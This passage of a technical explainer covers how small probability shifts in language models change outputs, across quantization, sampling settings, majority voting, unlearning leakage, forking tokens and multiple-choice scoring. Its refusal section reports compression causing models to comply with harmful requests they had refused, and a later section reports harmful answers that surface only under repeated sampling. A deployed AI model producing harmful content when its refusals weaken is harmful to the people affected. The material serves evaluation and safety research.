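| 27B, Q4_K_M | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 27B, NVFP4 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

In the Q4_K_M format, the 27B model answered only six fewer questions correctly, even though 436 right answers became wrong, because almost as many wrong answers became right. The changes did not cancel in the NVFP4 rows, where both models lost many more right answers than they gained.

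Most flips occurred on questions where the original model was unsure. The 9B model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and these accounted for all the flips in Q8_0, 90% of those in Q4_K_M and 86% of those in NVFP4. The margin predicts this pattern, because an option with a probability of at least 0.7 has a margin of at least 0.85. Still, NVFP4 changed 11 of the 18,125 answers to which the 9B model had given a probability of at least 0.9.

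Some of the changes in the table have causes other than the weights. Running the unrounded 27B model on the software used for the Q4_K_M version changed 156 answers. On a smaller set of 2,400 questions, restarting the server changed up to 22 of the NVFP4 27B model's answers, whereas quantization to NVFP4 changed 136. Small rounding differences can flip answers near a tie, as in Wu and Xu's experiment, so a flip rate is easier to interpret beside the rate for two runs of the same model. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend repeating the restart more than once, because one pair of NVFP4 runs differed on 4 answers and two other pairs on 22.

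### Refusals lost to compression

A few flips can matter a lot when they affect refusals of harmful requests. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed the KV cache, which stores results from earlier tokens that a model uses to predict the next one. With 4-bit storage, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model complied with 50 of 328 harmful requests (15.2%) that it had previously refused.

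To explain such losses, they treat a refusal as a single decision with a margin m and model compression as random noise with a normal distribution. If the noise in the margin has a standard deviation of σ, the probability that a refusal flips is

Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 16% if the margin equals one standard deviation, 2.3% at two and 0.1% at three. The expected share of lost refusals is the average of this probability over all refused requests. If most margins have a similar size, a modest increase in noise can put many refusals at risk together.

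Xu and colleagues use this idea to explain sharp collapses. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals with 3-bit storage and 91.8% with 2-bit storage. They call their explanation of why margins cluster in some models heuristic. The formula alone can't account for a 91.8% loss, because its noise is as likely to strengthen a refusal as to weaken it, which keeps the flip probability below 50%. A larger loss requires a systematic push towards compliance or a wider breakdown of the model.

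### Sudden jumps in larger models

The same arithmetic applies when the change comes from a larger model instead of an intervention. Suppose four models of increasing size answer 1,000 questions with two options each. In the smallest model, the logit of the right option minus that of the wrong option is between −1.2 and −0.8 on every question. Each larger model raises this difference by 0.5.

| Model | Logit difference | Average probability of the right option | Accuracy |
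|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −1.2 to −0.8 | 0.27 | 0% |
| Second | −0.7 to −0.3 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Third | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Largest | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.62 | 100% |

The probability rises steadily, but accuracy jumps because almost all the questions cross the threshold together. If the logit differences in the smallest model had been evenly spread from −6 to 4, each step would have raised accuracy by only five percentage points.

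Tests that require an exact match can produce a sharp rise in scores in a different way. If an answer has k parts and each is right with probability s, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability s^k. As s rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the score on a five-part answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. With 20 parts, the score is about 1% when s is 0.8 and 12% when s is 0.9.

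These calculations are central to a dispute over "emergent abilities", which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined as abilities that are present in large models but not in smaller ones. On some tests, small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric produced the jumps. In their model, the loss per token, which is the negative log-probability of the correct token, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. For an answer of L tokens,

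accuracy ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative. The expression in square brackets is the probability of getting one token right. This probability rises smoothly with N, but raising it to the power L makes accuracy rise steeply on long answers.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used arithmetic problems and GPT-3 models of four sizes to test whether the choice of metric makes abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply between sizes, but performance improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of edits needed to reach the correct answer. With more test questions, the smaller models' accuracy was low but above chance, where a smaller test might have shown zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent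 abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

The outputs were the same under both metrics, so the arithmetic test is good evidence that a metric can create an apparent jump, but it does not show that every reported jump has this cause. The model also assumes that errors in different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue.

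*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to edit distance as an alternative metric because it counts one wrong digit as a single error even if the result is off by 7,000. A model could therefore get steadily better at producing correct digits without becoming useful for arithmetic. The 2022 paper had already reported three tasks on which performance still jumped under metrics that give partial credit for similar wording. This is weaker evidence against the metric explanation, because such scores need not rise in proportion to the probability of a correct token.

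A more direct test is to look for jumps in the probabilities themselves. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) did this for two multiple-choice benchmarks, using versions of models saved during training. Once the training loss fell below a certain level, accuracy and the probability of the correct option both rose suddenly. The threshold between right and wrong answers cannot explain a jump in that probability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

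In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) suggest that chance in training can explain sudden jumps in performance between model sizes. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models failing almost completely and others succeeding. The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could still see a sudden jump if a run failed at one size and the run at the next size succeeded.

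The two clusters remained when exact match was replaced with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. If exact match alone had created the gap, the continuous measure should have removed it. The clusters appeared abruptly, at a depth of three layers in one series of models, which suggests that the task also requires some minimum capacity. Many runs at larger sizes still failed.

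To test a larger language model, Zhao and colleagues reset the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different random seeds and continued training. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, some models scored close to 0% on that test because they did not produce answers in the required format. Others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The log-probabilities of the correct answers also formed separate clusters, but the general training loss did not. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently scored around 25% or higher with the same data. This experiment only partly reproduces training from scratch, and much of the difference between the clusters reflects learning an answer format rather than facts.

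## Sampling: when a small shift changes how often an answer appears

The sharp threshold behind these flips applies to greedy decoding. Under sampling, any shift in an answer's probability changes how often it appears, even if the most likely answer keeps a wide lead. At a temperature of 1, when Ottawa's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.426, it appears in about 43 of 100 runs instead of about 60.

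A single run cannot show this change. If a researcher runs the model 100 times before the intervention and 100 times after, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two counts by about 7, so a drop of 17 would probably stand out. With ten runs before and ten after, the expected drop is about 2, and chance typically moves the difference by slightly more than that.

Probabilities also vary without any intervention. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times on the same prompts, each time batched with other questions, and tracked the ten most probable tokens at each step. In about 90% of cases, a token's probability varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the runs, but in roughly 1% it varied by 5 points. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, so the large swings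 occurred at probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, where a given logit change affects probability most. Without repeated runs of the unmodified model, it is hard to attribute a shift of a few points in that range to an intervention.

### How temperature turns a slope into a step

A temperature of T divides the margin between two tokens by T, which raises their odds to the power 1/T. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a story continues after "The battle that ensued" with "was" at 70.3% and "lasted" at 9.5%, odds of 7.4 to 1. At a temperature of 3, the odds should be the cube root of 7.4, or 1.95 to 1. The published probabilities at that temperature, 11.9% and 6.1%, match this.

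If the other tokens gain Ottawa's lost probability in proportion to their original probabilities, the odds of Ottawa over Toronto fall from 4:1 to about 2:1. At a temperature of 1, Ottawa's share of the runs that output either city drops from 80% to 66%. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds fall from about a million to one (4^10) to about 900 to one. Toronto now appears more than a thousand times as often as before, a relative change of over 100,000%, but still in only about one run in 900.

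When the two cities' probabilities are closer, a low temperature instead makes a small shift more visible. The table gives Ottawa's share of the runs that output either city.

| Odds of Ottawa to Toronto at T = 1 | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 99.9999% | 100% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 72% | 99.99% |
| 1 to 1.1 | 48% | 28% | 0.01% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 0.1% | 0% |

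If s is Ottawa's share and T is the temperature, s changes at a rate of s(1 − s)/T per unit of margin. At a tie, this rate is 1/(4T), which is 0.25 at a temperature of 1, 2.5 at 0.1 and 25 at 0.01. At any other margin, one of the two shares shrinks so fast as T approaches zero that the rate also approaches zero, despite the division by T. The curve of s against the margin therefore becomes a step at zero, which is the greedy rule.

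### Cut-offs that bring thresholds back

Truncated sampling, such as the top-p rule that *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, sets a cut-off and gives the tokens that miss it a probability of exactly zero. A shift that moves a token across the cut-off can make that token start or stop appearing in samples.

With top-p sampling at a threshold of 0.5, Ottawa at 0.60 reaches the threshold alone, so every run outputs it. After its probability falls 29% to 0.426, Ottawa is below the threshold, so Toronto is added to the sampling pool. Ottawa now appears in only 66 runs out of 100, although it is still the most probable token and greedy decoding still outputs it.

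Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's, usually 0.05 to 0.1. *Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this sets a fixed maximum distance in logits. With a fraction of f, a token is kept if its logit is no more than ln(1/f) below the most likely token's. That distance is 2.30 for a fraction of 0.1 and 3.00 for 0.05.

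This cut-off can be abrupt, as another example from Nguyen and colleagues shows. In a sentence about what a rainbow refracts, at a temperature of 3, "light" has a probability of 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. A fraction of 0.1 puts the cut-off at 3.44%, so "water" falls just below it and never appears. If "water" rose to 3.5% and the other two stayed the same, it would appear in 7.6% of draws.

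Whether a token is kept depends on its rank under top-k, on the total probability of the tokens ahead of it under top-p, and on its probability relative to the most likely token's under min-p. In *p-less Sampling*, Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) propose a cut-off equal to the sum of all the squared probabilities. Ottawa and Toronto alone bring this sum to at least 0.38 before the fall and at least 0.23 after it. Toronto's probability, 0.15 before and 0.215 after, is below the cut-off both times, so every run would output Ottawa.

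Temperature can also move a token across the cut-off without any intervention on the model. Tang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to pick a random digit. At a temperature of 1, min-p with a fraction of 0.1 kept only digits. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the leading digit's probability from 0.11 to 0.04, which lowered the cut-off from 0.011 to 0.004 and admitted the invalid token "123". Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature because temperature does not change their order.

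### Majority votes

Voting over many samples restores a winner-takes-all rule for whole answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that samples several chains of reasoning for the same question and returns the most frequent final answer. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the vote then always returns the most probable answer, so accuracy on any one question tends to either 0 or 1. That answer can still differ from the greedy answer, because an answer's probability is the sum over every chain of reasoning that leads to it.

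A vote needs more samples when the top two answers are closer in probability. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives 4/(p₁ − p₂)² as a rough upper estimate of the number needed to identify the leader with 95% confidence, where p₁ and p₂ are those answers' probabilities. If Ottawa and Toronto were whole answers, the estimate would be about 20 samples before Ottawa's probability fell and about 90 after. For two answers at 0.40 and 0.35, it would be about 1,600. A shift can therefore make a vote of fixed size less reliable even if it doesn't change which answer is most likely.

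*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) used at least 80 answers per problem to estimate how accurate majority voting would be with unlimited samples. For GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, the estimate was 90.0%. With five samples, the majority answer was right 85.4% of the time, and at least one of the five answers was right 91.0% of the time. In the 5.6% of cases that make up the difference, the model produced the correct answer but not often enough to win the vote.

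The table compares the procedures for the fall from 0.60 to 0.426, with the lost probability again spread in proportion.

| Procedure | Ottawa before, per 100 runs | Ottawa after, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 100 |
| Majority vote over very many samples | 100 | 100 |
| Sampling at T = 0.1 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 60 | 43 |
| Top-k, k = 2, at T = 1 | 80 | 66 |
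| Top-p, threshold 0.5, at T = 1 | 100 | 66 |

### Rare outputs and repeated use

A vote discards rare answers, but some outputs matter even if they appear only once. If an output has probability p on each of n independent draws, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that an answer with probability p appears at least once in 1,000 independent draws is 63% when p is 0.001 and 86% when p is 0.002. The effect of doubling p depends on the number of draws. In ten draws, the chance rises only from 1% to 2%, and in 10,000 draws it exceeds 99.99% for both values of p. The expected number of appearances doubles in every case.

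In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results of greedy and sampled tests can differ. For each of 313 harmful requests, they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1 from each of five models. A trained classifier judged every answer. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

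| Model | Greedy answer | Any of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same greedy score, and so do many requests that differ greatly in risk. The right-hand column counts a request if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so a high figure does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually complies. A classifier that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would also mark 63% of requests through those errors alone. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the classifier wrongly flags at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers, so such errors are unlikely to explain the high figures for the Llama models.

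Measuring such probabilities by plain sampling takes many samples. Estimating a probability of 0.0001 to within about 10% takes around a million, and distinguishing 0.001 from 0.002 with reasonable confidence takes about 12,000 from each model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that deployed models run so often that outputs too rare to observe in testing will still occur in use.

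Deployed models also receive many different requests. If each of n requests has its own probability pᵢ of producing some output, the chance of at least one appearance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If an answer has a probability of 0.0001 on each of ten thousand independent requests, the chance that it appears at least once is 63%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude models give out dangerous information and found cases where the combined risk was high although no single request had a high probability.

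Jones and colleagues also tested whether a small evaluation can predict the results of a larger one. They measured the probability of a specific harmful output for each request, took the ten highest values and extrapolated how the maximum would grow with more requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a problem early, but a factor of ten is a wide range. For example, an output with a probability of 0.001 has a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a 63% chance.

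Most of these measurements used the probability of one fixed text, so they did not count other wordings with the same content. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one request would exceed a probability of one half. They did not test what happens when users' requests change after the evaluation.

### Judging unlearning by samples

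The choice between greedy and sampled tests matters especially for unlearning, or training a model to forget particular information. A model can pass a greedy test as soon as another token becomes more likely than the first token of the answer it was trained to forget, even though that answer may still have a substantial probability.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) examined a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy answers suggested that the information was gone. Scholten and colleagues then sampled answers, counted those containing the relevant keyword and calculated an upper confidence limit on the probability of a leak. This limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. An upper limit is higher than the observed rate and falls as the sample grows,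 so those questions did not necessarily leak in more than 10% of runs.

They also drew 1,024 answers to a question from TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Pairs of unlearning methods with identical greedy scores had clearly different distributions of sampled scores. For two methods, the average sampled score across the benchmark matched the greedy score, so the greedy test measured the typical answer accurately but not the spread. In a separate test on harmful requests, sampled answers were on average more toxic than the greedy answer in all three models.

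Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows with repeated questions. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. If the score is simply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers leaks. They drew 200 answers per question and averaged over every possible selection of k. If c of n answers leak, the estimate is

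1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A question with two leaks in 200 answers scores 0.01 at k = 1 and 0.87 at k = 128.

These are some of their results on TOFU, with answers sampled from Llama-3.2-1B at temperature 1 without truncation. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
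| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Trained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. The second row weakens that conclusion, because a model never trained on the facts also rises to 0.622. It presumably guesses some answers correctly, such as an author's field, and the judging model may accept some wrong ones. Only the excess over this row is evidence of retained knowledge. For NPO, that excess grows from 0.037 at k = 1 to 0.123 at k = 128. BLUR-NPO and RULE-GradDiff score below the row throughout. They suppress correct answers that a model without the facts would sometimes guess, which differs from forgetting but may be desirable for dangerous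 information.

Some questions must leak often and others hardly ever, because eight samples reveal only 48% of the answers under NPO. If every question had NPO's average leak probability of 0.206, eight samples would reveal 84%. The ranking of the methods can also depend on the number of samples, k. LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO at k = 1 but more at k = 128.

Truncation affected leakage on TOFU more than temperature did. With top-p at 0.2, leakage stayed almost constant as k grew, even at a temperature of 1, whereas without truncation it rose with k even at a temperature of 0.2. A top-p threshold of 0.2 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2, so most steps are effectively greedy and repeated runs produce little new text.

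A greedy test therefore shows what a model outputs by default, and a vote over many samples shows which final answer it reaches most often. Neither can detect that a leak has become twice as likely if the leak is still far less likely than the most probable answer. Only the leak's probability under users' temperature and truncation settings shows how often it will appear.

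## From the next token to the full written answer

Changing one token is certain to change the answer only if the answer is one token long. Asked for the capital of Canada, a model may write "The capital is Ottawa" or "It is Ottawa". An intervention that makes "It" more probable than "The" changes the first token chosen by greedy decoding, but both answers name Ottawa. At another point in a text, a switch between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities can lead to a different city.

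One formula covers both cases. When a model is about to choose its next token, the probability that its text will end in a particular answer is

P(answer) = Σ p(w) × P(answer | w)

The sum runs over every possible next token w, and P(answer | w) is the chance of reaching that answer once the model has written w. The effect of a flip on the final answer depends on how much P(answer | w) differs between the old token and the new one, not on the margin between them. If 98% of the continuations of both "The" and "It" name Ottawa, a flip between them doesn't change how often the answer names Ottawa. If the two tokens are the first digits of different results in a calculation, one may almost always lead to the right answer and the other almost never.

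### Improbable openings and correct answers

In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) measured how much the first token of a reply matters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They ranked the possible first tokens by probability, forced the model to begin with the token at a given rank, and let it write the rest as usual. Typical openers were "First", "Let" and "To". In one example, the openers ranked 19th and 20th were "Convert" and "Initially".

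| Model | Probability of top opener | Probability of 20th opener | Correct with top opener | Correct with 20th opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.653 | 0.00001 | 87.69% | 85.41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.773 | 0.00000005 | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 0.000004 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Gemma4-31B-it | 0.995 | 0.0000003 | 96.66% | 96.63% |

In Gemma4-31B-it, the top opener is about three million times as probable as the 20th, a difference of about 15 logits. Forcing the model to start with the 20th opener instead of the top one lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. Some individual answers may still have switched between right and wrong, but at most 6.7% of them, because each opener led to an error in about 3.4% of cases.

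The other models lost more accuracy. Qwen3.6-27B's error rate rose from 3.6% to 9.9%. On BigMath, a harder set of problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell by almost a fifth, from 31.04% to 25.38%.

In the version of Gemma4-31B without instruction training, first-token probabilities were more evenly spread, and accuracy fell from 70.01% with the top opener to 55.30% with the 20th. An opener's probability therefore partly predicted whether the answer would be right. Kim and No suggest one way training could weaken this link. A common form of reinforcement learning gives every token of a successful reply the same credit, including the opener. The most probable opener appears in the most replies, so it has the most chances to gain probability, whether or not it helped. In their training runs, the top opener's probability rose steadily, but the comparison of the two Gemma models does not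 show which training stage caused the difference between them.

The forced openers did change the rest of the text. Even without their first token, replies that began with the 20th-ranked opener varied more in meaning than ordinary samples did. The models mostly reached the same number, but the text leading to it differed. In a story or an essay, the whole text is the answer, so such differences would change the answer.

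### Forking tokens

Some tokens do decide the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call a token a forking token if replacing it with another probable token leads to a very different result. They looked for such tokens in the output of GPT-3.5, now an old model. GPT-3.5 first wrote a greedy answer to each question, usually with step-by-step reasoning. At every position in that answer, the researchers substituted each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations. A second model extracted the final answers, which the researchers combined using the formula above to get a distribution of final answers for every position. Each question required about a million tokens, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

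In a physics question, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model stated its result as 9.8 m/s². The correct option was 8.9, which the model had reached in its preceding equation. At the first digit of the stated result, the token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%, a logit difference of only 0.62. A modest shift in those two logits would probably have made the answer correct.

In another question, the most probable final answer was the correct actress, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote that an actress born on a certain date was Mia Sara. After that, nearly all continuations ended in Mia Sara. The model's estimated confidence would have been about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. The probability of an answer at the end of a chain of reasoning is conditional on everything the model has already written, so it can be close to 1 even if the model would often reach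 a different answer when starting from the same question.

Forks also occurred at tokens with little meaning. In one word problem, the most likely final answer was $3,528 or $504 depending on whether the model opened a parenthesis at a certain point.

Bigelow and colleagues summarized each task in two ways. They used a statistical model to detect abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers along the greedy text. They also estimated a survival rate, the chance of sampling a whole text without choosing an alternative token that greatly changes the outcome. If hₜ is the total probability of such alternatives at position t, the survival rate over T positions is

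(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)

The formula printed in the paper is one minus the product of the h values, which would rise with length, but the plotted curves fall. When there were two possible answers, an alternative counted if it moved at least 42 percentage points of probability from one answer to the other.

| Task | Greedy texts with an abrupt change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
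| Joining last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Story endings | 7% | 0.27 |

Survival rates can be low even if no single token is very risky. With a 3% risk at each of 50 positions, the survival rate is 0.22. The coin-flip task had no abrupt changes but a survival rate of only 0.20, because abrupt changes are measured only on the tokens the model wrote, while the survival rate also covers tokens it might have written.

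The survival rates are rough estimates, each based on 30 sampled continuations. The researchers weighted each continuation by its probability, even though probable continuations already appear more often in a sample. A few very probable continuations can therefore dominate an estimate, which may make a token's effect look more abrupt than it is.

In GSM8K, most of the abrupt changes came in the middle of the text. This fits Kim and No's finding that the opening word matters little on the same problems. It also means that a per-token flip rate cannot be converted directly into a share of changed answers. If compression changes 2% of greedy tokens independently, 98% of 200-token texts will contain at least one flip. The number of those texts that end in a different answer depends on whether the flips fall on opening words and synonyms or on digits and names.

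### First tokens and written answers to multiple-choice questions

Many tests nevertheless use only the first token to determine the model's answer. The tester lists options labeled A to D and takes the letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's choice, even if "Sure" or the first word of a refusal is more probable than any letter.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the first-token method's answers with the written answers of six models from 2023. They used MMLU and 414 questions on public issues from American opinion surveys. Each question appeared ten times with its options in different orders, and the models answered by greedy decoding. For the opinion questions, the researchers trained a classifier on hand-labeled replies to identify which option the model had chosen, and it was 99% accurate on test replies. The first-token method could also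 select a "Refused" option.

On the opinion questions, the two methods disagreed in 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B and 13.3% for Llama-2-70B. Refusals caused much of the disagreement. Llama-2-7B declined to answer 51.4% of the questions, even though one letter always had a higher probability than the others. But a considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals.

The prompt format also affected how often the first-token choice and the written answer differed. Telling the model to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but did not remove it. Showing a sample question with the answer "C" produced more mismatches than this strict instruction, again in five models. With the sample question, Llama-2-70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly.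 The first-token probabilities partly measured a tendency to copy the sample answer.

On MMLU, which has right answers, the results were as follows.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
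| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Comparing accuracy misses most of the disagreement between the two methods. For Mistral-7B v0.1, they chose different options on 15.1% of questions, but their accuracies differed by less than one point.

Wang and colleagues also found that, in five of the six models, written answers to the opinion questions depended less on the order of the options. Refusals may explain part of this, since a model that refuses a question whatever the order of the options is perfectly consistent.

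A reply can begin with an option letter that is not its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token test would score as A. To address this, the paper proposes prefilling, which supplies the opening words of the reply so that the next token should be the chosen letter.

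### Newer models

The gap remains large in some models of 2026, and it can go either way. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports these accuracies on a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge:

| Model | By token probability | By written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% |

Gemma-4 scores 27 points higher than Qwen3.6 by one method but 40 points lower by the other. The two methods must have marked at least 40.9% of Gemma-4's answers differently. We can't tell from these totals whether Gemma-4 wrote wrong answers or wrote right ones in a form that the scoring program missed. Such misses are common enough to matter. On a related test, where the program reads only the final line, changing the prompt's style changed a model's score by up to 40 points, with a median of 7.

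*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that scoring candidate answers by their probability gave lower average results than scoring written answers on every multiple-choice benchmark it tested. Part of the difference may arise because the model can reason in a written reply before answering, but must answer immediately in a probability test. If so, the lower scores reflect a harder task as well as a different scoring method.

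There are still reasons to score answers by comparing the options' probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores university-level mathematics questions this way because no program has to extract the answer from a longer reply and the result does not depend on temperature or other sampling settings. It also argues that this method reduces the influence of the options' order. Wang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for first-token probabilities in older models, so this advantage needs to be tested for each model and scoring method.

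*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses two measures of confidence in an option. The first is the probability of the option's letter as the first token, and the second is that probability divided by the total for all the option letters observed. If A has a probability of 0.02, B has 0.01, and nearly all the rest belongs to openers such as "Let", the first measure gives A a confidence of 2% and the second gives 67%. The paper states that neither measures the probability of the final answer a model gives after reasoning.

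### Two tests of the same sentences

Similar disagreements arise outside multiple-choice tests. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) studied misgendering, here meaning the use of the wrong pronoun for a person whose pronouns the text has already given. Some tests of misgendering compare probabilities and others examine generated text, and the researchers converted three datasets so that both kinds of test could use the same items.

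The probability-based test takes a sentence with a gap, such as "___ rarely showed any emotion", and fills it with "he", "she", "they" and the newer pronoun "xe" in turn. The version with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice. In the generation-based test, the model continues a text for 50 tokens and a program checks the first pronoun. The researchers converted gapped sentences for the generation-based test by cutting the text off before the gap and letting the model continue. They also tried letting the model continue after the completed sentence. They converted open-ended items for the probability-based test by turning the first pronoun in the model's continuation into a gap.

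Across six models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families, the two tests disagreed on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of items with the pronoun "xe". On the MISGENDERED dataset, their results were almost uncorrelated for nearly every model and pronoun. Two tests can agree often even if their results are uncorrelated. If each independently marks 90% of items as correct, they agree on 82% by chance.

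The correlation was much higher on TANGO (between 0.40 and 0.76), where the gapped sentences came from the models' own text. The researchers conclude that models would be unlikely to write the ready-made sentences in the other two datasets, so the probabilities of those sentences are a poor guide to what the models write.

### When the two tests must disagree

Subramonian and colleagues also derive how often the tests should differ. Leaving aside differences in length, the probability-based test selects the pronoun p that maximizes

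P(p | text before) × P(text after | text before, p)

A model that generates text has not seen the words after the gap, so only the first factor affects its choice. If the next token is one of the candidate pronouns, the chance that plain sampling picks a different one from the test's choice p* is

1 − P(p* | text before) / Σ P(p | text before)

where the sum runs over the candidate pronouns. This chance is smallest when p* is also the most probable next pronoun. Even then it is zero only if the other pronouns have no probability at all.

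Suppose "they" has a probability of 0.30 as the next token, "she" 0.15 and "he" 0.05. If the rest of the sentence is equally probable after each, the probability-based test selects "they". When sampling produces one of these three pronouns, it differs from the test's choice 40% of the time. If the rest of the sentence is three times as probable after "she" as after "they" or "he", the test selects "she", and the sampled pronoun differs 70% of the time. Greedy decoding writes "they" in both cases, so it matches the test only in the first.

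The formula gives the rate at which the two tests produce different pronouns, which can be higher than the rate of conflicting verdicts measured in the experiments. If "they" is correct in the second case, the probability-based test marks the model wrong. The generation-based test does too when the model writes "he", so the verdicts conflict 60% of the time rather than 70%. The derivation also assumes sampling without truncation, but the experiments used top-k and top-p sampling.

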